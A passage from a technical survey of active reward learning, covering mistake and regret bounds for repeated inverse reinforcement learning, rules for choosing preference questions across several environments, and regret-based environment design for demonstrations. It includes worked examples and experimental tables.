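which is O(d² log(d/ε)). The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, however long. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, it allows about 1,065 mistakes.

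Amin and colleagues use the binary search to prove that some mistakes are unavoidable. They draw each entry of θ at random. In each task, the system must either take nothing or collect θ(j) + R(j) for one state j. Nature picks R(j) so that, given everything the system has learned, the total is as likely to be positive as negative, which means the system is wrong about half the time whatever it does. The person's reaction reveals which half of the range θ(j) is in, and nature then centres the task on the new range. Each pass through the d states causes about d/2 mistakes, and nature can make about log(1/ε) passes before the errors are too small to count. So any algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. The learner that designed its own tasks got the same information from the person's choices without having to guess first.

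The two bounds are far apart. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the full version of the lower bound guarantees only five mistakes.

### Fixed environments and single runs

When the learner has to work in one fixed environment but can choose the task rewards, Amin and colleagues set the task reward R to −c, the negative of the current guess c. If the guess were right, every policy would then be worth zero, so any difference the person sees between policies comes from an error in the guess. If the error is large and the learner proposes a bad policy, the person objects and the ellipsoid shrinks. Because the number of mistakes is limited, the error must eventually become small.

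How small depends on how varied the available policies are. If they all spend the same time in each state, the person has nothing to correct. Amin and colleagues define a diversity score by putting the vectors x of the K policies side by side in a matrix, subtracting their average from each, and taking the smallest of the matrix's d singular values. This number measures how much the policies differ in the direction in which they differ least. After O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks,

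> error in any state ≤ ε · √((K − 1)/2) / diversity score.

If the system can choose A, B or C, with A as the reference, the score is 0.58 and the error is at most 1.7ε. If an attempt to get C succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise yields A, the score falls to 0.07 and the error can be as large as 14ε. If the system cannot get C at all, the score is zero and there is no guarantee. The score is also zero in the home and office example, because every policy spends the same share of time at home.

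The theorem guarantees only that a suitable sequence of tasks and tie-breaks exists. When all policies look equally good, the system must propose the worst one, but it cannot identify that policy. K can also be very large, but the bound still holds if the learner uses a small, varied set of policies.

People usually show single runs rather than complete policies, which requires a different protocol. A single run can go well or badly by chance, so the person judges individual actions and objects to any whose value is more than ε below the best. They then demonstrate from the state where the error happened, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state and might by chance go worse than the system's. The system averages a batch of these corrections before it cuts the ellipsoid. With high probability, the number of mistakes stays within a bound of order d²/ε², apart from logarithmic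 factors. For ten unknown values, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound for complete policies by about half and the bound for single runs more than a hundredfold.

### Paying in mistakes

The ellipsoid algorithm does not use information about future tasks. A policy-aware score needs a target set before it can rank questions, but here the system learns which of the person's values matter from the tasks as they arrive. It incurs regret because it learns this late. In the running example, it would have no reason to learn about C until environment 2 came up. It would then have to guess, with an expected loss of 1.5 that question 2 could have removed in advance.

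The first guesses are also crude. The system starts from the centre of the cube, which is zero in every state, so in its first task it pursues only the task reward and ignores anything else the person cares about, like the car that boxes in its neighbours.

The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, and it counts a fatal crash and a scratched bumper as one mistake each. Years of familiar tasks could come before one that exposes a serious error. The scale from −1 to +1 doesn't help much. If a fatal crash is worth −1, a scratch might be worth −0.0002, and the person would have to set ε at perhaps 0.0001 to correct scratches. With ten unknown values, the bound would then allow about 2,585 mistakes, any of which could be a fatal crash.

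Whether this is acceptable depends on when the person intervenes. If they examine each proposed policy before the system acts, even a disastrous proposal leads only to a review and a demonstration. But they must review every task, including the many that need no correction, and foresee what each policy would do. In the version with single runs, the system has already acted by the time the person objects.

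Either way, the person has to notice the mistake. Amin and colleagues think this is reasonable, because the person only has to give a yes-or-no verdict and because a flaw the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is hard to accept when the harm appears late or falls on somebody else. The system also learns nothing from an unnoticed mistake, so it can repeat it indefinitely.

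A more cautious system could ask for a demonstration whenever it might be making a mistake. But the bound would no longer apply, because an answer that confirms the current guess may rule out very little. Suppose one outcome has an unknown value, which is really −1, and ε is 0.1. In each task, the system can take this outcome or nothing, and the task reward for taking it rises from about −0.9 to +0.9 in steps of just over 0.1. A system that asks whenever it could lose more than 0.1 has to ask in all 19 tasks, because each answer lowers the highest possible value only slightly. The ellipsoid algorithm makes only three mistakes in the same tasks, but it loses 0.99 on the first. Asking 19 times is better if the person cannot accept a loss that large.

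### Adding up the losses

Later work mostly adds up the regret over all tasks instead of counting mistakes, so that large errors weigh more than small ones. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a navigation service that recommends a route without knowing how the driver weighs travel time against traffic, turns and distance. If the service then sees the driver take a different route, the difference between the two routes cuts the space of possible weights, just as a mistake does in repeated IRL.

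One of their algorithms cuts through the centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged set of candidates instead of the centre of an ellipsoid. Any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37 per cent, on each side, so the cuts remain effective with many unknown values. Over T rounds, errors smaller than about d/T add up to no more than about d, so the algorithm can ignore them. Larger errors occur in at most O(d log T) rounds, and the total regret is also O(d log T).

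Using the centre of gravity instead of the ellipsoid's centre would also improve the bound on mistakes. Amin and colleagues' proof would then give a limit of about 2.2d · ln(4/ε), or 80 mistakes instead of 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. This is of the same order as their lower bound, so the extra factor of d in their original limit comes from using ellipsoids. Neither paper states this result, and centres of gravity are much harder to compute.

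Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on computation in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. They point out that earlier methods with logarithmic regret have to store a list of constraints that grows with every round. Their method also achieves O(d log T) regret, but it uses a standard online update that needs the same amount of computation per round however long the sequence gets.

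Sakaue and colleagues also allow for a person who doesn't always choose the best option. In the ellipsoid algorithm, one wrong demonstration can discard the half that contains θ. Their more robust method instead adds a term of order √(Δ · d log T) to the regret, where Δ is the person's total loss from poor choices, so four times the loss only doubles the term. This regret compares the system with what the person did, not with the best available choices, because a person who did nothing in every round would reveal nothing about θ. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) has another bound with a square root of this kind. To compare the system with the best available choices, it adds the person's total loss to the system's regret relative to the person.

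A driver's correction can also be incomplete, meaning that the chosen route is better than the ones on the screen but still not the best. Gollapudi and colleagues show that with very many routes to choose from, the worst-case regret can then grow exponentially with d. The guarantee improves if the service can show a list and the driver still reveals the best route of all. If regret counts only the gap between that route and the best one on the list, a list of about d⁴ routes keeps the total to O(d² log d), however many rounds there are. With ten features, the list would need roughly 10,000 routes, which is too many for a driver to read.

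If a person always chooses optimally, the regret bound need not depend on T, even without lists. Sakaue (2026) proves in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that the expected total regret can stay below a constant times √d if the person's weights and the available options are vectors of length at most one. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant in the proof is 2²¹, about two million, which Sakaue did not try to reduce. Regret in a single round is at most 2, so with d = 10 the bound is uninformative for the first three million rounds. It is also unknown whether any algorithm can reach this rate in a reasonable running time. Sakaue lists a more practical algorithm by Cai and colleagues, which has total regret of order d and needs only one optimisation and about d² arithmetic operations per round.

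### When the learner's policy is the environment

In the work so far, the learner or nature sets the task and the person responds alone. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) has the learner and the person act together in the same environment, with a shared reward function that only the person knows. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy, which the person sees before choosing their own. In one example, the two steer a cart through a grid of locked doors. The learner decides which doors to unlock, and the person decides which way to push. The learner's policy therefore determines the maze that the person faces, so each attempt to help also lets the learner test what the person prefers.

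Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the system's policies could produce any dynamics at all, every reward function would have a single environment in which the person's optimal behaviour identifies it, up to scale and a constant. That environment depends on the reward function, so the system cannot pick it in advance. Once the system has a guess at the reward function, it can use the result to check that guess in one episode.

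Kleine Büning and colleagues' algorithm keeps all the reward functions that fit the person's responses so far, selects one using a random objective, and follows the best policy for it. Like the ellipsoid algorithm, it acts on a guess and learns when the person's behaviour contradicts that guess. The average regret converges to zero if every guess that makes the pair perform badly can also produce a response that contradicts the guess. This condition can fail if, for example, a system wrongly keeps a door locked and the person takes the best remaining route, exactly as the guess predicts, so that nothing prompts the system to open the door. Kleine Büning and colleagues don't say how fast the regret falls, and they leave open how the rate depends on the system's power over the dynamics.

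The experiments used simulated partners in a seven-by-seven maze with three hidden rewards and in random environments with 200 states. Within a few episodes, the method's regret fell well below that of a learner that had seen only the partner's response to one randomly chosen policy. When partners sometimes chose badly, more runs under the same policy also improved the estimate, but runs under new policies improved it much more. Because the baseline learner saw only one arbitrary environment, the experiments show that seeing several environments helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing them well.

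## How is a score for one environment extended to several?

A system that knows its target environments in advance can ask questions before it acts, unlike a learner in repeated IRL, but it then needs one ranking of questions for all of those environments. In the running example, question 1 helps only in environment 1, where it scores 0.5, and question 2 helps only in environment 2, where it scores 1.5. Someone has to decide how to combine the scores, and different reasonable methods lead to different questions.

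### Two rules for a single environment

Two existing rules avoid the heavy computation behind the exact policy-aware score by measuring information about something narrower than the reward function.

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, scores a question by the information it gives about the difference in value between two candidate policies. They considered using information about which policy is best, but the system would then need a probability for every possible policy and would waste questions on separating policies of almost equal value. IDRL is simplest when the belief about rewards is Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, because the system can then use the variance to measure its uncertainty about the difference. If each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, the variance that remains after a question doesn't depend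 on the answer, so the system can compute it before asking.

In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, IDRL's policy had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen by information gain about the reward. In a driving simulator, IDRL's advantage over information gain was small. Across a set of standard robot tasks, IDRL learned faster on average from 1,400 simulated comparisons, but it did worse than random questions on a few tasks.

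Bajgar and colleagues call their rule PAC-EIG, for "probably approximately correct" and "expected information gain". Its goal is a policy whose regret stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In each state, the system compares its current choice with every alternative action under the reward functions that remain possible. It labels the choice correct if nothing is lost, approximately correct if the loss is below ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. Information is useful if it helps settle these labels. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because the weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a policy that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than ε overall.

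PAC-EIG gives the same label to a loss just above the threshold and a much larger one, whereas IDRL is more likely to select questions about a difference in value when that difference could be large.

### Treating several environments as one

The simplest extension treats the target environments as separate regions of one large environment, where chance decides in which region a run begins. If each region's probability equals its environment's weight, a policy's value in the large environment is the weighted average of its values in the small ones. Any single-environment rule then applies as it stands. For the exact score, with w for the weights, this gives

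> score(q) = Σ w(e) · score(q in environment e), summed over the target environments.

If environment 2 has weight p and environment 1 has weight 1 − p, question 1 scores 0.5(1 − p) and question 2 scores 1.5p, so question 2 is better once p exceeds 0.25. Environment 2 can determine which question is better even when it is less likely than environment 1, because more is at stake there.

IDRL switches from question 1 to question 2 at the same point if the beliefs about B and C are normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Two plans that make different choices in both environments differ in value by (1 − p)B + pC, apart from signs, with variance (1 − p)² + 9p². Question 1 removes the first term of the variance and question 2 removes the second, so question 2 is better when 3p > 1 − p, or p > 1/4. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a distribution over environments in future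 work, but warn that the existing method may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises.

The weighted average is the right rule for someone who trusts the weights and cares about total reward over many runs. The weights should then reflect both how likely the system is to encounter each environment and how often it will act there. However, a large loss in one environment can barely lower the average if that environment has a small weight. Someone also has to supply the weights, and a later section covers the consequences of getting them wrong.

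A policy-aware score may also help less when the target set is broad, because there is little left to ignore. Bajgar and colleagues tested a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the current policy is expected to visit it. In a ten-by-ten grid with only two possible starting states, it reached zero regret by the fiftieth query, well ahead of information gain about the reward. The weighting made the difference, since plain PAC-EIG did no better than information gain there. In an eight-by-eight grid where runs could start anywhere, scoring by reward and scoring by regret worked about equally well. These results only hint that the advantage shrinks as more starting conditions count, because the grids also differed in size and in how reliably the expert acted, and each result rests on 16 random instances.

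### Guarding against the worst environment

Instead of averaging, the system can compute the Bayesian regret that it expects to remain in each environment after a question, and ask the question for which the largest of these figures is smallest:

> worst(q) = the maximum, over environments e, of Σ P(a) · BR(e, b|a), summed over the answers,

where BR(e, b|a) is the lowest Bayesian regret the system can reach in e after answer a. With environments 1 and 2, question 1 leaves a regret of 1.5 in environment 2, and question 2 leaves only 0.5 in environment 1. The worst-case rule therefore picks question 2 whatever the value of p.

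We now add environment 3, which offers A or D. D is worth +10 or −10 with equal chance, independently of B and C, and question 3 reveals which. The remaining Bayesian regret is as follows.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Question 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

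The worst-case rule now selects question 3, even if environment 3 has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up. The average rule would select it first only if environment 3 had a weight above about 13 per cent, with the other two environments sharing the rest equally.

This insensitivity to weights is both the main argument for the worst-case rule and the main argument against it. The rule protects a system whose designers cannot say how often an environment will occur, but anyone who adds a far-fetched environment with high stakes can redirect all the questions to it. Task length also matters, since an environment whose runs last ten times as long may have ten times the regret simply because there is more reward to add up.

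The rule can also fail to rank questions. If the person has no idea what D is worth, question 3 is unavailable, and environment 3 keeps its regret of 5 whatever the system asks. Questions 1 and 2 then tie with a question that reveals nothing, although each would remove all the regret in one environment. Breaking ties by the regret in the next-worst environment fixes this case.

A designer must also decide whether to take the worst case across environments before or after averaging over answers. Suppose regret is 1 in each of two environments, and the answer to a question will remove the regret in one or the other with equal chance. The expected regret is 0.5 in both, so the formula above gives 0.5. But after either answer, one environment still has a regret of 1. Someone who wants the system to end up safe in every environment should therefore average the worst regret over the answers, which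 gives 1, the same as before the question.

### Staying below a limit everywhere

Another way to combine environments, based on Bajgar and colleagues' criterion, is to maximise the probability that actual regret, not Bayesian regret, stays below a limit in every target environment. In the running example, a system that guesses wrongly loses 1 in environment 1, 3 in environment 2 and 10 in environment 3, and only the losses that reach the limit count.

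| Probability of staying below the limit everywhere | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Question 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Question 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Question 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.5, all three questions are equally good, because any wrong guess exceeds the limit and the score doesn't depend on by how much. With a limit of 2, question 1 is no longer useful, and with a limit of 5, only question 3 is useful.

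This rule suits a designer who must certify that a system is safe, since people can debate and check a requirement such as "at most a 5 per cent chance of losing more than 2 anywhere". But it doesn't limit how large the loss could be in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) similarly criticise an earlier percentile criterion for giving no bound on performance.

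Checking the environments separately can also set a stricter limit than necessary. Keeping the risk below 0.25 per cent in each of 20 environments keeps the total risk below 5 per cent, however the failures are related. But if all the failures would come from the same mistaken belief, a limit of 5 per cent in each would be enough.

Plain PAC-EIG suits this goal because it targets small losses in every state, including states the policy rarely visits. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of queries it needs is finite, but their bound is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, ε and δ of 0.1, and an expert as reliable as the one in the ten-by-ten grid, the bound is about 1.5 trillion queries. It grows with the square of the number of states, so joining ten such environments into one would make it a hundred times larger.

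### Replanning or a single policy

All these calculations assume that the system recognises its environment and makes a new plan there. A household robot that knows which kitchen it is in can do this, but a controller with a policy fixed at the factory may not be able to. For the average rule, the difference is the order of two operations:

> replanning: Σ w(e) · the maximum over π of V(π, e)
>
> single policy: the maximum over π of Σ w(e) · V(π, e),

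where V(π, e) is the expected value of policy π in environment e. The single policy can never do better, and the gap affects which questions are worth asking.

Suppose the system has two buttons and can't tell environments 1 and 2 apart. The left button always gives A. The right button gives B in environment 1 and C in environment 2. With equal weights, the right button is worth (B + C)/2. Question 2 scores 0.75, the same as it would for a system that replans. But once the system knows C, question 1 is worthless, because whatever B is, the right button is worth at least 1 if C is +3 and at most −1 if C is −3. A system that replans would still gain 0.25 from question 1.

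Under the worst-case rule, a system that can replan finds the best policy in each environment and then looks for the environment with the largest regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments for demonstrations in the same way. A system that must use a single policy instead picks the one that keeps the largest regret across all environments as small as possible. Some of that regret can remain even when the system knows everything about the person. If B is −1 and C is +3, the best policy presses the right button with probability 3/4, which loses 0.75 on average in each environment. If the score ignored this limit, the system might keep asking questions to reduce regret that no answer can remove.

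### Worst cases without probabilities

So far, the system has had a probability for every reward function. Regan and Boutilier instead keep only the set of reward functions that the person's answers allow. They find each policy's largest regret across the set and choose the policy for which it is smallest. They call this smallest value the minimax regret. If it is 2, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 2, whichever reward function in the set is the person's true one.

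In the running example, the minimax regrets are 0.5, 1.5 and 5, the same as the Bayesian regrets, because the system can halve the worst loss by choosing at random. The figures match only because the odds are even. If the probability that the person likes C were 1 per cent, the Bayesian regret in environment 2 would fall to 0.03, but the minimax regret would still be 1.5.

Regan and Boutilier contrast minimax regret with the more common maximin criterion, which maximises the worst possible value. If an option is worth between −1 and +100 and the alternative is worth 0, maximin selects the alternative because the option could be worth −1. This risks missing out on 100. Minimax regret selects the option about 99 times in 100 and risks a loss of about 1.

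Each question asks whether the reward for an action in a state is at least some number, and each yes or no answer tightens the limits on that reward. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so one can also phrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The system chooses which reward to ask about using the minimax solution and how often that solution's policies take each action in each state, so it concentrates on rewards that affect the current worst case.

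*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats the system's future use of the reward function as part of the problem. If the system will plan under different dynamics from those in which it received feedback, its loss is its regret under the new dynamics. The smallest worst-case loss the system can guarantee measures how uninformative the feedback has been for that use. A question's information gain is the amount by which its answer lowers this loss. Because the system doesn't yet know the answer, it assumes that each question will get its least helpful answer and asks the question with the largest information gain under that assumption.

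The rule extends to several environments if one defines the loss as the largest regret across them. Lazzati and Metelli take a similar approach when they know only that the future use belongs to some set, for instance by minimising the largest error over all possible runs.

A system can also use their measure to decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose two reward functions remain. Action 1 is best under the first, and action 2 is best by 0.01 under the second. A system that stops only when the same action is best under every remaining reward function would ask another question, but it could take action 1 now and lose at most 0.01.

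The main drawback of dropping probabilities is excessive caution. In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, six pieces of feedback were consistent with any difference in value between two policies from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, could have been wrong by as much as 0.82, but the true difference was 0.39, so the error was only 0.19. Their simulations cover estimates like this one but don't test the rule for choosing questions.

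These methods also depend on each answer ruling out some reward functions. If a person sometimes answers carelessly, no single answer can rule any out with certainty, so the worst case never improves. If the system excludes reward functions anyway, it may discard the true one, which is also a risk with the ellipsoid algorithm.

A Bayesian system can plan with its average reward function in every environment, but a minimax system has to keep the whole set of candidate reward functions and solve a new minimax problem in each environment. Suppose two reward functions remain, and options X, Y and Z are worth 10, 0 and 5 under one and 0, 10 and 4 under the other. If a minimax system must choose one of the three, it takes Z, which can fall short of the best available option by at most 6, whereas X and Y can each fall short by 10. In a second environment that offers only X and Z, it takes X, which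 can fall short by at most 4, because Z can fall short by 5. No single reward function ranks Z above X in the first environment and X above Z in the second.

### Counting the planning problems

For 20 target environments and 500 candidate comparisons with two answers each, the average rule with replanning needs 20,000 plans, one for each combination of environment, comparison and answer. The number of sampled reward functions does not affect this count, because the system plans only for their average.

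The worst-case rule does depend on the samples. To compare regret between environments, the system must compute what a fully informed agent could achieve in each one, which requires a plan for every sampled reward function. These terms cancel when comparing questions within one environment, but not between environments. With 1,000 samples, the rule needs another 20,000 plans, which the system can reuse for all the questions in a round. Doubling the number of environments doubles both this count and the earlier one, but doubling the number of answers affects only the earlier one, which also doubles.

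Demonstrations have far more possible answers than comparisons. Ten steps with four actions each allow about a million sequences, so 500 possible demonstrations in 20 environments would require more than ten billion plans. In practice, a system has to sample a few likely answers.

With PAC-EIG and IDRL, the number of plans doesn't depend on the number of questions or answers. PAC-EIG plans once for each sampled reward function in each environment and then sorts the results into labels, so the example needs 20,000 plans. IDRL plans only for its candidate policies, so ten candidates would need 200 plans. Even so, IDRL took about 40 hours in Lindner and colleagues' swimming-robot experiment, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. Computing the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours but raised the regret from 2.4 to 7.6, which was still lower than with random questions.

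Using a single policy for all environments reduces the number of problems to solve under the average rule from 20,000 to 1,000, one for each question and answer. Each problem is much harder, though, because the best action in a state depends on which environment the system is probably in, and that depends on how its earlier actions would have turned out in each environment.

Minimax regret takes the most computation. Regan and Boutilier alternate between choosing a policy and searching for the reward function and rival policy that maximize that policy's regret. The search has one yes-or-no variable for each action in each state, or 400 for 100 states and four actions. They speed it up by allowing fractional values, but the resulting figure can understate the true minimax regret and is no longer a guarantee. They solve the problem once per round and use the solution to pick a question, whereas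 Lazzati and Metelli's rule would need a separate minimax solution for every combination of environment, question and answer, or 20,000 in the example.

Under any rule based on the worst environment, the system can discard a question as soon as its remaining regret in a single environment exceeds the worst case of the best question found so far. In the running example, a system that evaluates question 3 first gets a worst case of 1.5. It can then reject questions 1 and 2 after evaluating them only in environment 3, where both leave a regret of 5.

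## Which environment should the next demonstration come from?

A system that learns from demonstrations has to choose the environment for the next one. Changing the environment is often easy. A researcher can move an obstacle or alter the road conditions in a driving simulator in minutes, but every demonstration takes up a skilled person's time.

Two papers propose different rules for this choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues request the next demonstration in the environment where a system acting on its current belief would do worst. Villin and colleagues request it where there is most left to learn from the person's behaviour. Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis worked on both papers.

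### Asking where the current belief would do worst

Write BR(e, π) for the Bayesian regret of policy π in environment e. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the environment that attains

> the maximum, over environments e, of the minimum, over policies π, of BR(e, π).

The minimum is the regret that remains when the system plans as well as its belief allows, which means planning for the average reward function. The maximum selects the environment where this remaining regret should be largest. This quantity is called the maximin Bayesian regret, though it has little to do with the cautious maximin criterion from the previous section.

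In the running example, the remaining regret is 0.5 in environment 1 and 1.5 in environment 2, so the first demonstration comes from environment 2. The person takes either C or A, which reveals the value of C and reduces the regret in environment 2 to zero. The next demonstration comes from environment 1, and after that the maximin Bayesian regret is zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the system can stop once the maximin Bayesian regret is zero, because the best policy for the average reward function is then also the best policy for the person in every available environment. Regret is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero under every reward function still possible under the system's belief. The person's own reward function is one of these unless the system has wrongly excluded it.

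A small Bayesian regret does not guarantee a small true regret. Suppose the largest Bayesian regret is 0.01 and the belief gives the person's true reward function a probability of 0.001. The true regret could then be as high as 10, because a regret of 10 with that probability adds only 0.01 to the average.

The algorithm built on this rule is ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian IRL). In each round, it samples reward functions from the belief, finds the environment with the largest regret under that sample, observes the person there and updates the belief. To combine demonstrations from different environments, it calculates the probability of each demonstration given a reward function and the dynamics of that demonstration's environment, then multiplies these probabilities together.

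Finding the worst environment can be harder. In one experiment, the system could choose among 15 sets of dynamics in each of 50 states, which gives about 6 × 10⁵⁸ environments. ED-BIRL avoids checking them all by going through the states, picking the dynamics that most increase the regret in each, and repeating this until the values settle. The result is approximate. If the environments can't be broken down into a separate choice for each state, the system has to plan in every environment or in a random sample of them.

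The main test of ED-BIRL used a maze with three goal squares, worth 1 each, and strips of lava, worth −1. A simulated expert headed for the nearest goal. The system could add, move or remove obstacles, but not goals or lava, and was given two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, and three mazes with randomly placed obstacles still missed at least one. In another layout, even eight random mazes missed at least one goal because the expert kept going to the same goal. These results illustrate how the method works, but they come from individual runs, so they don't show how reliable it is.

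The experiment with 50 states did measure average performance. Over ten demonstrations, ED-BIRL consistently lost less reward across 500 test environments than systems that chose environments at random or always used the same one. It even did slightly better in the original environment than the system that had seen only that environment. These averages cover only five randomly generated problems.

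### A version for larger problems

Maintaining a full belief about rewards is impractical for a robot with continuous movements, so for such problems Kleine Buening and colleagues use adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's and extracts a reward function from that network. They extend AIRL to several environments by giving each environment its own network. The networks share a reward function but have separate shaping terms, because shaping that fits one environment's dynamics may not fit another's.

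The resulting algorithm, ED-AIRL, replaces the belief with a set of reward functions, one estimated from the demonstrations in each environment visited so far, and treats them as equally likely. It also fits one reward function to all the demonstrations together, as its best guess. The next demonstration comes from the environment where this best guess performs worst according to the separate estimates.

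The substitute is crude because each estimate ignores what the person has shown in the other environments. Suppose the person has shown in environment 2 that C is good, but the estimate from environment 1, where C never appears, happens to give C a value of −2. ED-AIRL would still calculate a nonzero regret in environment 2, even though the person has shown what to do there. So the proof about zero regret does not apply to ED-AIRL.

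Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL on a maze with continuous movement and on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. For each task, they varied a base environment by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robot's body. This gave 20 environments for demonstrations, including the base environment, and 10 held-out environments for testing.

Every method received 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL spread them over five environments, or ten in the maze, always starting with the base environment. A second method did the same but chose the other environments at random, and plain AIRL received all 50 in the base environment. The researchers then trained new policies with each learned reward function and measured the true reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The table gives averages with standard errors.

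| Task | Environments | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | Base only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | demonstration | 68 ± 4 | 52 ± 7 | 33 ± 9 |
| | held-out | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | demonstration | 63 ± 7 | 59 ± 6 | 38 ± 3 |
| | held-out | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | demonstration | 40 ± 11 | 40 ± 13 | 29 ± 9 |
| | held-out | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | demonstration | 80 ± 19 | 45 ± 4 | 40 ± 9 |
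| | held-out | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

In the held-out environments, random choice did slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the regret rule did better in the maze and on Swimmer. All four differences are smaller than two standard errors. Averaged over the tasks, the held-out score rises from about 37 with the base environment alone to 51 with random choice and 57 with the regret rule. About 70 per cent of the regret rule's improvement therefore comes from seeing several environments, regardless of how the system picks them.

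The maze shows what can go wrong with only one environment. The expert in the base maze collected three targets in the order right, middle, left, and plain AIRL learned a reward function that favoured this order. If something blocked the target on the right, the learned function penalised collecting the others. ED-AIRL's reward function didn't favour any order.

Choosing environments well can't make up for a poor learning method. On a fifth task, a simulated robot called Ant, all three versions of AIRL scored between −86 and −97 in the held-out environments, far below a random policy. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward function, scored 69. It also scored 130 on Swimmer, where the best version of AIRL scored 69.

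### Does high regret make a demonstration informative?

The regret rule scored at least as well as random choice on every set of demonstration environments, but not on every held-out set. The differences are too small to be strong evidence, but the pattern would make sense because the formula covers only environments where the system can request a demonstration. It uses each of them as both the query environment and the target environment.

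The rule works well for the chosen environment if the person never makes mistakes and shows a complete policy, because the system can then copy that policy and reduce its regret there to zero. In that case, the demonstration's policy-aware score, with the same environment as query and target, equals the regret that the rule maximises. The rule also avoids some useless demonstrations. In the continuous maze, ED-AIRL consistently avoided an environment in which the agent could not move, whereas random choice sometimes picked it.

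But a demonstration in an environment with little regret can reveal a lot about other environments. Suppose the system in the running example can also set up a tasting, where the person first chooses between A and a tenth of a portion of B, then between A and a tenth of a portion of C. Because little is at stake, the regret in the tasting is only 0.2. A system following the regret rule therefore asks for demonstrations in environment 2 and then environment 1, although a single tasting with a reliable person would have revealed the values of both B and C.

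A demonstration from a high-regret environment can also yield no information. Suppose that in one environment the person gets to choose between A and D in only one run out of ten, but D is worth +100 or −100 with equal chance. The regret there is 5, so the rule selects this environment first. If D doesn't come up, the system has learned nothing, the regret is still 5, and the rule selects the same environment again. On average it takes ten demonstrations for D to come up. A system with a budget of five demonstrations has a 59 per cent chance of learning nothing.

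The person's reliability matters too. With a temperature of 1, a person who likes both B and C would choose B in the tasting about 52 per cent of the time and C about 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In environment 2, with a full portion at stake, they would choose C about 95 per cent of the time. So for a somewhat random person, large stakes make a choice more informative about which option is better, which partly supports the regret rule.

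A more complete score would measure the regret that each possible demonstration would leave in all the target environments, as in the previous section. The tasting would score best when the person is reliable, and environment 2 when they are not. But the regret rule takes much less computation because it doesn't require predicting what the person will do.

### Asking where most information remains

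One can also rank environments by how much they would reveal about the reward function. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) choose the environment with the highest expected information gain, although their experiments vary only the starting state. Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (*AMBER*, a 2024 workshop paper) choose environments that maximise the entropy of the person's behaviour, a measure of how varied it is.

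Villin and colleagues measure information by how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a change in the reward function. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights θ, and assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. V\*(e, θ) is the value of the best policy in environment e, including the bonus. Its first derivatives with respect to the weights are the feature totals that this policy collects on average. Its second derivatives form the curvature matrix H(e), which measures how those totals change with the weights. The directions with positive curvature make up the environment's identifiable subspace.

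In environment 1, with a temperature of 1, the only unknown weight is B's value, and V\* is log(1 + exp(B)). Its first derivative is p, the probability that the person takes B, and its second derivative, the curvature, is p(1 − p). If B is worth +1, the person takes it 73 per cent of the time, and the curvature is about 0.20. If C is worth +3, the person in environment 2 takes it 95 per cent of the time, and the curvature is only about 0.05. A few observations are then enough to show that C is good, but estimating how good it is takes many, because the person would take C 98 per cent of the time if it were worth +4, and 95 per cent is hard to distinguish from 98.

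The system adds up the curvature matrices of all the demonstrations so far to get H_k, the information it has accumulated after k of them. It then compares this total with what each environment would add:

> g(e) = the maximum, over directions v, of (v · H(e)v) / (v · H_k v).

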